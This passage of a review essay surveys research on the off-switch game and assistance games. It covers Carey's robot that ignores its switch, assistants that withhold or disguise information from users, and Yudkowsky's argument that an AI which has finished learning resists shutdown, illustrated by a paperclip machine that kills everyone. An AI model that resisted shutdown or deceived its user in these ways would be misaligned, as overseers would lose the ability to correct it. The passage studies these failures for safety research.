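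They also found, less expectedly, that the optimal robot, which solves its model of the human exactly, is more exposed than a cruder robot to misjudging how error-prone she is. The cruder robot learns from her orders by maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and picks the goal that makes her past orders most probable. The misjudgment only rescales this robot's estimate, so its actions stay the same, while the optimal robot's actions change. This fits poorly with Russell's slogan that a better AI brings a better outcome.

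The cruder, maximum-likelihood robot can also test its own list of features. Almost any single order is best under some goal, so with the right features the robot should nearly always agree with an order considered alone. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey the first ten orders and check how often it would have agreed. If it disagreed too often, it concluded that features were missing and kept obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and did not worsen it when none were.

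### A mistake the machine cannot see

Ryan Carey thought that such checks miss the reason for having an off switch. His paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a programmer's error that the robot doesn't know is possible. In his game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The robot has the correct formula in nine cases out of ten. Otherwise, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot believes that the action is worth 2 + 52θ.

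The faulty formula gives the risky action a value of 2 or 54, so the robot prefers it to the safe one whatever it believes about θ. It could learn θ perfectly and still choose wrongly. In 5% of games, the formula is faulty and θ = 1. The robot loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person tells the robot to do.

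Adding an off switch doesn't change what the faulty robot does. The robot expects more reward from finishing the action than from stopping, so it ignores the order to switch off. The theorems about deference don't apply to this robot, because they assume that a robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

Carey then tries some repairs. If engineers hard-wire the robot to stop when told to, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down when it disobeys. She gets 1 in the nine good cases and 0 in the tenth, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the state in which the order works, it does, and the losses return. A large reward for stopping makes every robot stop, including the ones that work. Engineers could instead give the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. In Carey's version, whether the robot then avoids the switch depends on trivial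 details, such as whether the detour slightly lowers or raises its reward.

He also shows how a robot could pass the test of Milli and colleagues and still be dangerous. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, so it treats them as a single action, and whenever it tries to perform that action it does the bad one. The person always chooses the good action, so the robot predicts her perfectly and passes. It then does the bad action in every round, which means that if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

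The problem also arises outside Carey's example. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a no-go theorem for agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its setting, some states that people regard as catastrophic earn the agent slightly more than zero, while being off earns exactly zero, so an agent in one of those states loses reward by letting anyone switch it off.

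Milli and colleagues describe robots that disobey, and so does Carey, but they draw opposite lessons. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Milli and colleagues for the view that disobedience is a feature of the framework and Carey for the view that it is a bug. But they describe different robots, and disobedience is useful in a robot that understands a person better than she expresses herself and harmful in one with a sign error. Each robot will calculate that it is the first kind. A person outside may be able to tell them apart, which is a good reason to want a switch that works without the robot's agreement.

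### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the machine may not always wait for the person's decision, even when the person is perfectly rational.

In their main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files from a person's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following amounts:

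| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average is −1, so she switches the assistant off. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she lets the code run, and the overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. When the assistant waits, she can infer that the code is modern and allow it only on version 2.0, so modern code yields 0 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

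The assistant can't tell her which type of code it has, so it signals the type by whether it waits to ask her. She would learn nothing from this if it always asked. If it could tell her the type directly, it could always wait, and she could allow the two profitable combinations and refuse the others, for an average of 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the machine knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the machine always waits. If the machine knows everything the person knows, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. Between these extremes, the machine can wait less when the person knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking. Because it then asks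 only about the other type, she can use her new information to decide whether that code should run, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Limited communication can backfire in the same way. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting. Similar reversals occur when a person gets better information but infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask, so signalling can't be the whole explanation. More information gives the pair new combinations of cases to choose from, and the best of them may involve less waiting.

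These are small constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues say it is an open question how often anything similar arises in practice. Their model also keeps several of the original assumptions, including that there is only one round and that asking for feedback carries no penalty. They credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the original game's main results depend on the assumption about feedback. For example, when the gardening robot is 99% confident, asking even an owner who never errs is worth only 0.2 to it, so if the penalty for interrupting her is larger than that, it cuts down the tree without asking.

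### Hiding information for the person's benefit

An off switch is also of little use to a person who doesn't know what is going on. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares her goal would ever keep information from her. They count an action as interference if it gives her a less informative observation than another action with otherwise identical effects.

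One of their results is encouraging because the best assistant reveals its own errors, whereas earlier work had found that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages. In the example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine that keeps no logs by default, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which scores 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which scores 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and scores 0.5 on average. More generally, an assistant that knows nothing the user doesn't know never needs to interfere.

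But they also find three reasons to interfere. In the first, she asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. It can't speak to her, so it deletes the ones that won't work from the list. This is fairly harmless, and if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more about what will work from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that once one takes the assistant's whole policy into account in this way, there is always a best pair of policies that avoids interference.

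In the second case, she is choosing between two computers for a job. The assistant will have to choose for her later, so it tries to learn whether she prefers machines built around graphics chips or ordinary processors. Both available machines have ordinary processors, but the assistant disguises one as a graphics-chip machine and watches which she picks. Most people would call this deception, even though the assistant does it to serve her better.

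In the third case, her mistakes give the assistant a reason to simplify what it tells her. She has to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. The assistant can give her a manual, which shows exactly how much is at stake, or a summary, which shows only which setting is better. She errs more often when less is at stake, so with the manual she chooses well when the stakes are 7 but often slips when they are 1. With the summary, she treats every choice as worth 4, the average. At a moderate rate of error, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual.

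The first two reasons disappear if she and the assistant can freely tell each other everything. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because communication takes time and people and machines will sometimes misunderstand each other. The third reason doesn't depend on private information.

### Adding the learning step

Two later reformulations of the off-switch game try to make it more rigorous. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, recasts it as a game in which chance decides whether the robot is uncertain and whether the person is rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that this version treats an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own utility, and that the robot never learns her preferences. It criticises the original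 game more mildly, saying that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not fully develop its game theory.

The paper's alternative is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) had already set out this approach. The person's message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to carry out a new plan, do nothing or defer to her. She chooses with some random error, and is more likely to get a choice wrong when the two options are close in value to her.

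As before, if the person is rational, the robot always leaves her in control. If she makes errors, the robot will defer only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utility. Suppose it predicts that the new plan beats the present arrangement by exactly d, where d is positive. Carrying out the plan earns d. Deferring earns d times the probability that she approves, which is less than one, so the robot never defers. This is the case in the last row of the gardening table, and it matters in practice because a standard neural network that produces a single best estimate has the same defect.

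In the signalling game, misreading the mayor who can't rank a library against a clinic also gives the robot less reason to defer to her. If she is forced to choose, she may answer differently on different days, and the robot may mistake this variation for error.

For shutdown itself, the authors propose giving the instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Whether the robot defers to the instruction then no longer depends on how confident it is. They admit that such a priority would be hard for a robot to learn from people's choices. It also wouldn't help Carey's robot that confuses shutting down with something else.

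### Whether the limits count in the paradigm's favour

Defenders can present this sequence of results as evidence that the research paradigm is working. The later papers build on earlier work, and much of what they found is unfavorable to the original result. Each drops an earlier assumption and shows what follows, and the two from 2024 also give conditions under which the resulting problems disappear. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell all co-wrote both the off-switch paper and the paper on obedience, which found that their best robot disobeys fallible people. Russell also co-wrote the two 2024 papers.

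The most damaging result, though, came from a critic, Carey, whose research had the support of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Carey argues that the guarantee fails where people need it most. An off switch is meant for cases where every other precaution has failed, including giving the machine the right prior. But the incentive to wait is strongest in a machine that has the right prior, is unsure of itself and knows nothing the person doesn't, and such a machine is unlikely to need switching off urgently.

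Some of this criticism is weaker than it looks. If a machine shares a person's goal and knows more than she does, it has no need to wait for her, but she has no reason to object, since by assumption it does what is best for her on average. The same is true of a machine that is confident and right. Private information and confidence become dangerous when the machine may be wrong about the goal in a way that its model excludes. The criticism therefore depends mostly on misspecification, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed as future work in 2016.

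Little later work addresses this. Milli and colleagues made a start by studying missing features, and Carey gave examples of worse errors. But the two papers from 2024 study optimal play in games whose structure both sides know, and the signalling game assumes that the robot knows the correct prior and how error-prone the person is. Carey had asked for a shutdown module that was small and simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work despite large errors elsewhere, and that the machine would have no incentive to remove. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. The proposal to give shutdown absolute priority comes closest to what he asked for, but it still relies on the machine to recognise the instruction and to have learned the priority correctly.

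## The dispute over a machine that has finished learning

Carey's robot ignored its off switch because a programmer had made a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, fully updated deference, applies to any machine that defers to people only because it is unsure of its goal, since it loses that reason as it learns. No theorem or experiment has settled this dispute, so the evidence consists of arguments, many of them from blog posts and their comments.

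### The option missing from the game

Yudkowsky points out that a real machine would have an option that the off-switch game leaves out. His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine is unsure which of several very different goals people have, and no single plan does well under all of them.
2. People know more about the goal than it does. If they shut it down and pursue the goal themselves, they will probably do better than the machine would by guessing. If it had no other choice, it would accept shutdown.
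3. But it can also refuse, get the missing information from people, and then pursue the goal itself. If it is more capable than they are, this is better than guessing and better than shutting down.
4. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to defer. It averages over whatever doubts remain and maximises the average, as it would a fixed objective.
5. A capable machine can see this coming. So it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now, while it is still uncertain, in order to be around to use what it learns.

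Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explained the objection in October 2022 with a machine that makes office supplies. It thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers each equally likely. It starts on the blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, and it rules out blue. Suppose the right product is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. Suppose also that people working alone would achieve 0.6, and that finding out what they want costs 0.01 (these last two numbers are invented). The table shows what each option is worth to this machine, and to one that still has a hundred possible goals:

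| Option | Two goals left | A hundred goals left |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, or make a mixture | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Accept shutdown and leave the job to people | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Refuse, find out, then do the job | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A machine that is unsure of its goal does better by accepting shutdown than by guessing the goal, and the advantage grows with the number of possible goals. Proponents therefore expect a very uncertain machine to defer. But the machine would do better still by refusing shutdown and finding out what the goal is.

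To show why this might be terrible, Alexander imagines people who try to build a machine that cares about their preferences and only partly succeed. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. It resists when they try to shut it down. They argue that it can't be sure of the colour, and that people left to themselves would fill the universe with good things, many in the right colour. So if it cares more about colour than about paperclips, they say, it should let them. The machine asks for their favourite colour, they tell it red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

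This machine really was uncertain, and it really did learn from people. But it was uncertain only about the colour.

Making the machine's uncertainty harder to remove doesn't seem to block the extra option. If the machine believes that nothing people do reveals their goal, it learns nothing from their decision to shut it down and has no reason to accept it. If it believes that people's behaviour fits all the remaining goals about equally well, then whatever people would do after a shutdown must be fairly good under each of those goals, and a more capable machine can probably find something better under all of them. If some doubt can never be resolved, the machine ends up at step 4. These arguments are informal, but each counts against the repair it addresses, because deference requires the machine to believe both that people's choices are informative and that it can't get the information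 any other way.

### Russell's replies

Alexander hoped to start a debate, and he published several replies from Russell with Yudkowsky's answers.

Russell objected to the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI play an assistance game. He thought it was true only of systems based on deep learning. Designers can write an objective into a rule-based program, and even AlphaZero, which learned to play board games, is partly an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky agreed that engineers can train powerful systems to pursue simple goals in artificial worlds they fully understand. But he said a paperclip differs from a position on a board, because engineers can reward a system for what a webcam shows but don't know how to direct it at the actual paperclips beyond the webcam. His answer still allows for assistance games in worlds like the Minecraft house, where a program can read every block.

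Alexander and Russell also disagreed about how much it helps to have a machine learn human values. Alexander had complained that this only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to get the rules for inferring those values right the first time. Russell compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. He argued that writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is progress over guessing the answer, and that Alexander's reasoning would imply that computer science has never made any progress.

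Yudkowsky conceded that learning human preferences is more promising than writing them down, because a rule that could correctly learn them is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he doubted that anyone knows such a rule, and said that having one would not help with shutdown. A perfect rule would produce what he calls a sovereign, a machine so well aligned that nobody needs to stop it, while an imperfect rule would produce a machine that pursues whatever it has learned and won't let people correct the rule. Russell's square root comparison is also weaker than it looks, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but nobody has a comparable check for learned values.

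Russell then said he expects the machine to start from a weak prior and converge gradually. As long as it might learn more, it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. He thought the objection assumed a machine absolutely certain of something false, which should never happen. Yudkowsky answered that the objection doesn't require certainty. The machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, and it can foresee that moment and defend itself beforehand.

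Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the extra option, in which the machine proposes only to keep observing. If observing might cause harm, for example because the machine is blocking the train tracks, the machine can't be sure that people will allow it, so under the theorem it has a reason to ask. Russell asked what the issue would be if observing were guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky's point about foresight suggests an answer. Watching is harmless only if what the machine does afterwards is harmless, so people may want to switch it off while it is still watching. If the machine's prior includes the possibility that its eventual plan is bad, it will treat their decision as evidence of that, and Russell is right. The paperclip machine can't do this because, under every goal it considers possible, staying on leads to more paperclips of the right colour. It can only conclude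 that the people trying to switch it off are mistaken.

Russell's diagnosis was similar. He said the example could only arise if someone gave the machine a prior that assigned zero probability to people wanting anything other than a universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours. He thought the example had little to do with off switches and only showed again that a machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

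Yudkowsky regards the three colours as a caricature of every prior that anyone can currently write down. The machine will keep learning until gathering more information is no longer worthwhile. At that point, he said, its average over the remaining goals will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky gave much evidence for this part of the case. Russell did not produce a prior that includes the truth about what people want. Yudkowsky made a claim about all the rules anyone knows how to state, but he did not prove it and only offered to show how any particular rule would kill people.

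Alexander declined to judge between them, but he thought the crux was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. He thought everything Russell wrote makes sense if that can't happen, and everything Yudkowsky wrote makes sense if it can.

### An error of 0.1%

An uncorrectable error might still be small. Alexander had claimed that the objection would apply even if the learned utility function differed from the true one by only 0.1%. Russell replied that if the prior excluded the true function but included one that differed by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, which would probably be far more than they could achieve without help.

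In his reply, Russell measures the difference by the outcome. If people get 99.9% of the possible value, they hardly need an off switch. But a small error in the description of what people value may cause a large loss.

Suppose the learned function U′ is within ε of the true function U* for every possible outcome. The machine chooses o′, the outcome that U′ ranks highest, although o* would be best for people. Then

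U*(o′) ≥ U′(o′) − ε ≥ U′(o*) − ε ≥ U*(o*) − 2ε.

So people lose at most 2ε, which supports Russell. But this limit holds only if U′ is accurate for every outcome the machine could bring about, including ones nobody has experienced or thought to rule out. If U′ is accurate for ordinary life but far too high for some strange arrangement of the world, a powerful optimiser will choose that arrangement because U′ ranks it highest.

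Now suppose that people care equally about a thousand things and the machine's list omits one, so 0.1% of the description is wrong. If their values simply add up, people still get at least 99.9% of what was possible, since the machine does as well as it can on the other 999. But if the missing item is breathable air, the machine has no reason to leave people any when it can use the oxygen for something on its list, and the other 999 things are worth nothing to people who can't breathe.

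Russell is therefore right about errors with small consequences, but he has not shown that a reasonable prior would lead to errors of that kind. Yudkowsky did not show that the errors would be fatal either, since a machine that had observed people for any length of time would have plenty of evidence that they value air.

### Why a machine that stops deferring might be fine

Rohin Shah accepts that an assistant would eventually refuse to be turned off, but he doesn't think this is a fault if the assistant has the right set of goals and the right model of the human. Similarly, the parents who care most about a toddler will not kill themselves because it wishes them dead during a tantrum.

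Nor does he mind that such an assistant ends up maximising a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because they expect to get them wrong, but a well-specified assistant would spend a long time collecting information first. Shah imagines a superintelligent one with a billion years in which to improve the universe. If it spends a thousand of them learning one more bit about what people want, it gives up a thousand years out of a billion, or one part in a million. If p is the chance that this bit lets it double the value of the outcome, the delay is worthwhile when

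(1 − 10⁻⁶)(1 + p) > 1,

which is true as soon as p is a tiny fraction above one in a million. Avoiding an existential catastrophe would improve the outcome by much more than that, so the machine has a strong incentive to keep checking.

The calculation assumes that a year of benefits is worth the same whenever it comes. But the formal model has a discount factor, and if the machine discounted the future by even 1% a year, benefits delayed by a thousand years would keep only about 0.004% of their value, so doubling them would not justify the delay. The calculation also assumes that no disaster happens during the delay, that no rival takes advantage of it, and that people alive today don't mind waiting. Because the calculation starts with a machine that already controls the future, it can't show that giving the machine that control was safe.

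Most importantly, the machine estimates p itself. If its prior excludes the truth, it gives no weight to the discovery that would matter most and will not spend any time looking for it. The office robot that had never heard of rubber bands would be in this position. Shah made an exception for misspecification in the same passage. His argument does show that a well-specified machine would have reason to keep learning for far longer than the paperclip story suggests, but Yudkowsky is mainly worried about misspecified machines.

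In another exchange, Shah argued that a machine can still defer to people after it becomes cleverer than they are. Parents are far more capable than their small children, but they stop what they are doing when a child cries in pain, because the child knows something they don't. His critic replied that the parents are only updating on information. They often overrule a child when they think they know better, and a superintelligent machine would be better at guessing people's interests than parents are at guessing a child's. If its values had drifted, it would probably notice before people did and prevent them from changing its values back.

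Shah did not claim that responding to new information in this way amounts to corrigibility, and he conceded that most assistants of this kind would fail a strict test of whether they accept shutdown, even early on.

### How thin the safety margins are

Lawrence Chan shared Shah's worry about narrow safety margins. He thought the machine would quickly stop being corrigible under almost any prior and update rule that people know how to write down, because obeying a shutdown order is not the best way to gather information. He considered mistakes in the prior very likely and, like Carey, thought they were exactly what people would want the off switch for. He was not rejecting the whole approach, since he agreed with Russell and Yudkowsky that having a machine learn human values is easier than writing them down.

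A commenter on Shah's defence argued that an assistant that can't be turned off makes the margins even narrower, and Shah agreed. The commenter was especially worried about machines that infer values only from what people do. Models of human behavior usually assume that people tend to choose actions with better results, with some random error. But hardly anything a person does on an ordinary day shows how she would rank mass enslavement against a humane utopia. For example, she probably won't spend the day writing a short computer program that brings about utopia, even though she would like the result. If a machine's model assumes that her actions reflect her ranking of such distant possibilities, small changes to the model could lead to very different conclusions about her values.

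Shah answered that any realistic machine would also learn from what people say, so people could simply tell it that enslavement is very bad. The machine couldn't believe everything it was told, so somebody would still have to work out how speech relates to values, but he thought enough work on the problem might lead to acceptable results. This answer is reasonable for outcomes that people can name, but it helps less with the ones that worried Yudkowsky, which nobody has thought to mention.

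Shah also suggested using an advanced system's abilities to improve its human model while people can still turn it off. That would be sensible, but it needs an off switch that works while the human model is still wrong, which an assistance game can't guarantee. The defenders therefore concede a good deal, because they have no reason to expect a badly specified assistant to let people fix it, even if they have reasons to expect a well-specified one to behave well.

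### Formal versions of the dispute

Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave examined a version of the extra option in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) by extending the off-switch game to a hundred rounds and giving the robot two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, it would obey. With 99 rounds left, its best strategy is to stay on, do nothing for the moment and then ask about the other action, which might be worth more than shutting down.

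This robot has the right prior and the person is perfectly rational, so a machine can refuse shutdown even when nothing is misspecified. Freedman and Gleave propose a simple repair, which is to give the person a third reply, "wait", that rejects a proposal but leaves the robot on. An order to shut down then means that nothing the robot could do is worth doing, so the robot has no incentive to disobey. The refusal in the hundred-round game was therefore mostly a failure of communication, and it was fairly harmless because the robot never carried out the action the person had rejected.

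Freedman and Gleave think this sort of behaviour deserves study. Most of their disobedient robots pause or act cautiously, and they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. However, their repair depends on the person not making mistakes, and she is likely to make more when she has to judge plans that cover many rounds.

A commenter thought the post put too much emphasis on human error, because a robot that knows exactly how a person goes wrong can allow for her mistakes. In the commenter's view, a robot that has finished learning causes trouble when its human model or its prior is wrong. A defender of the post agreed that this problem is severe and that nobody can eliminate it entirely, and favoured systems that stay uncertain about the human model itself.

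Gleave's own comment uses a more everyday example than the paperclips, a machine convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. Asking for chocolate won't change its mind, because it may decide you have a bias against admitting how plain your tastes are. He still didn't want strict corrigibility, since a robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug is useless. He wanted a way to pursue human goals while protecting against a wrong model, and said no good theory of this existed. He also said that, to his knowledge, the researchers behind CIRL never believed it solved the kind of misspecification Carey had described.

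Researchers who developed the off-switch game have not fully answered the objection. A machine that has learned everything it can about a person's goal resembles the machine in Garber and colleagues' model that never needs to wait for her. They warn that the payoff function it maximises may not capture all her preferences. If it doesn't, a machine that avoids shutdown to maximise that function could be a concern. They leave games with several rounds to future work, and cite the problem of fully updated deference as a reason to study them. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also planned to study such games, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* lists them as its next step.

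Philosophers have since taken up the question. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The second is close to Alexander's crux. Neth discussed the work at CHAI's own annual workshop, so the group has at least been willing to listen to the criticism. The conditions for deference have hardly changed in ten years. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still uses the three from the original off-switch paper: calibrated uncertainty, a fairly rational human and no other source of the same information.

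Several recent proposals try to get deference without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a machine five utility functions, for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. Deference takes strict priority over the task. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, observes that a machine with a partly learned goal often has an incentive to avoid further changes to it, and looks for ways to construct goals that let the machine accept updates. On MIRI's side of the debate, Wilbin summarises an interview in which Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the machine's only goal, arguing that any other goal would give it reasons to resist correction.

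These proposals are evidence that many researchers no longer expect uncertainty about human goals to keep an off switch working, but some are compatible with assistance games. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, studies when a person with limited time should check a machine's actions, and describes this as complementary to working out what she wants. A designer could use an assistance game to work out what people want and a separate mechanism for shutdown, which is close to what Carey recommended in 2017.

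## Worked comparisons with fixed reward learning

If engineers leave shutdown to a separate mechanism, assistance games still have to be better than ordinary reward learning at working out what a person wants while helping her. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and nine others, including Chan, Freedman, Dragan and Russell, makes the most direct case that they can be. Shah said on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, that the paper was meant to explain why he liked the existing models of assistance better than the alternatives. The paper argues from a few definitions and some small examples, several of them set in a kitchen.

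### Reward learning as a restricted assistance game

In the POMDP that the assistant faces once the human's policy π_H is fixed, the full state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. When it takes an action a_R, the person acts according to π_H, so the next state has probability

P(s′ | s, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R).

The sum runs over the person's possible actions, and T describes how the world responds to both players. The reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), is averaged over those actions in the same way. Asking the person a question is another action the robot can take, and her answer is part of what happens next.

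A reward learner splits learning and acting between two modules. The learning module passes its estimate, which may be a probability distribution over many reward functions, to an acting module that uses it without querying the human again. Shah and his co-authors show that this setup is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, one for communicating and one for acting.

An unrestricted assistant can follow any plan that a two-phase reward learner can, so the best assistant never does worse than the best reward learner. This is true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether the difference is ever large enough to matter. The examples show where a difference can come from.

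### A pie for Alice

In the first example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong, but all three pies need the same crust. A robot that uses assistance makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie. A reward learner can't form this plan, because it has to finish learning what Alice wants before it starts work.

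We can use invented numbers to work out how much the plan is worth. Suppose only apple and cherry are possible, and the robot thinks apple is 60% likely. It is five o'clock, and Alice will be home at six and wants to eat at seven. The crust and the filling take an hour each and can be made in either order. The right pie is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Alice loses 0.5 by answering a question and 2 by eating an hour late.

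A reward learner that must settle on an estimate at five makes an apple pie, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. One that does nothing until it asks Alice at six serves the right pie an hour late, which is worth 10 − 0.5 − 2 = 7.5. The assistant serves the right pie on time, which is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

| Robot's probability of apple | Guess at five | Ask at six, then start | Assistant | Assistant's lead over the better alternative |
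|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 0 |

Suppose the right pie is worth V, the likelier filling has probability p, a question costs c and the delay costs d. The assistant's lead over the reward learner is then the smaller of d and (1 − p)V − c, or zero if the smaller value is negative. In the last row, the assistant is so sure of apple that a question isn't worth its cost of 0.5, so it doesn't ask and behaves just like a reward learner.

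Of the assistant's two-point lead, 1.2 points come from being able to ask halfway through and 0.8 from choosing to begin with the crust, which both pies need. If the pies had nothing in common, the assistant could still start on the apple pie at five, ask at six, and start again if it had guessed wrong. It would then be late 40% of the time and earn 9.5 − 0.4 × 2 = 8.7, which is 0.8 less than it earns by starting with a shared crust.

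Having a reward learner's two modules take turns, with ten steps of learning, ten of acting, and so on, doesn't work because the modules still plan separately. Shah said that people often suggested this fix, and that the paper discusses it to show why it fails. At five o'clock the acting module treats the 60% estimate as final and plans an apple pie, so it has no reason to start with the crust instead of the apples. If it happens to start with the apples, it averages 8.7.

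Making the reward learner cautious doesn't help much either. Shah mentioned that such a system can maximise the worst-case reward instead of the average. But either pie might be the wrong one, so the worst-case reward is zero for both, and caution doesn't help the robot choose.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a more general version of making the crust first. In its game, the assistant can learn nothing about θ until a certain time, and then learns everything. Until then, the best policy balances the reward it expects to earn against how well it will be able to do afterwards, averaged over its possible goals. Ignoring any reward lost by asking the question, a finished crust at six o'clock is worth 10 whichever pie Alice wants, while a finished apple filling is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The paper connects the game to harmful side effects because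 the same calculation gives an assistant a reason not to break things people might need. The paper itself describes its model of the human, who hands over the complete reward function all at once, as simplistic.

### Fewer questions and more watching

Reward learners can ask questions too, and the second example is about which ones they ask. A new household robot asks its owner when she likes to eat dinner, which is useful to know. It then asks what colour she would paint her house, and where she would prefer to hide if aliens came from Mars. All these questions are about θ, because θ describes her goals for every situation, however unlikely. But only the acting module can predict which situations will come up, and it has no influence on what the robot asks.

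The robot has some reason to ask about the aliens, because in a two-phase system this may be its last chance to find out about them. An assistant can wait until a landing seems likely, so in practice it will never need to ask. A designer could have the learning module skip questions that are unlikely to matter, but the module would then have to predict what the robot will do and encounter, which means rejoining the two modules.

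In the third example, the robot helps in the kitchen without asking questions. It starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is likely to be useful under almost any goal. Meanwhile, its owner begins collecting ingredients for a pie. The robot sees this and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

A reward learner can also learn from watching people, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Shah has worked on robots that infer preferences from the state of a room, for instance from the fact that fragile vases are still standing. But the usual method treats the demonstration and the robot's own work as separate episodes, so the robot watches someone bake a whole cake and helps only with the next one. In an assistance game, the robot can help while the person is still baking the first cake, provided it already knows enough about kitchens and what people tend to want there.

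### What a toy kitchen can establish

These examples show that assistance differs in kind from fixed reward learning, because a robot that must finish learning before it acts can't start a job and ask about it halfway through, however good its estimate of θ. They don't show how often such situations arise or how much people would gain from a robot that handled them well. They also provide very little evidence about safety, because the worst outcome in the kitchen is that the robot makes the wrong pie.

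Shah was open about how idealised the argument is. It concerns whether an agent that was optimal for the paper's mathematics would do what people want, and leaves aside how anyone would build that agent. He thought algorithms for solving the mathematics directly still needed plenty of work. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the few earlier experiments with assistance games used around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

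Trained agents also fall short of optimal ones. In separate work with Paul Knott and others, Shah helped write simple tests for agents trained to collaborate. The tests used unusual situations in which the right action was obvious to a person. As Shah remembered it, some of the better agents scored about 70%.

Another idealisation is the fixed human policy. Shah pointed out in the same interview that people behave differently from one episode to the next and change as they learn. In principle π_H can depend on the full history, but that requires a model of how people learn. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* argued in 2019 that accounting for this learning can be important. In a later retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of the paper's authors thought the insight had been new at the time but "not that useful", because modelling human learning explicitly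 is hard.

### Whether multi-turn training closes the gap

RLHF has changed since 2020, and newer versions might do what the assistant does. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), a paper on improving RLHF, makes the same criticism of single-turn training that Laidlaw and colleagues make, and also blames such training for language models' poor planning in long conversations.

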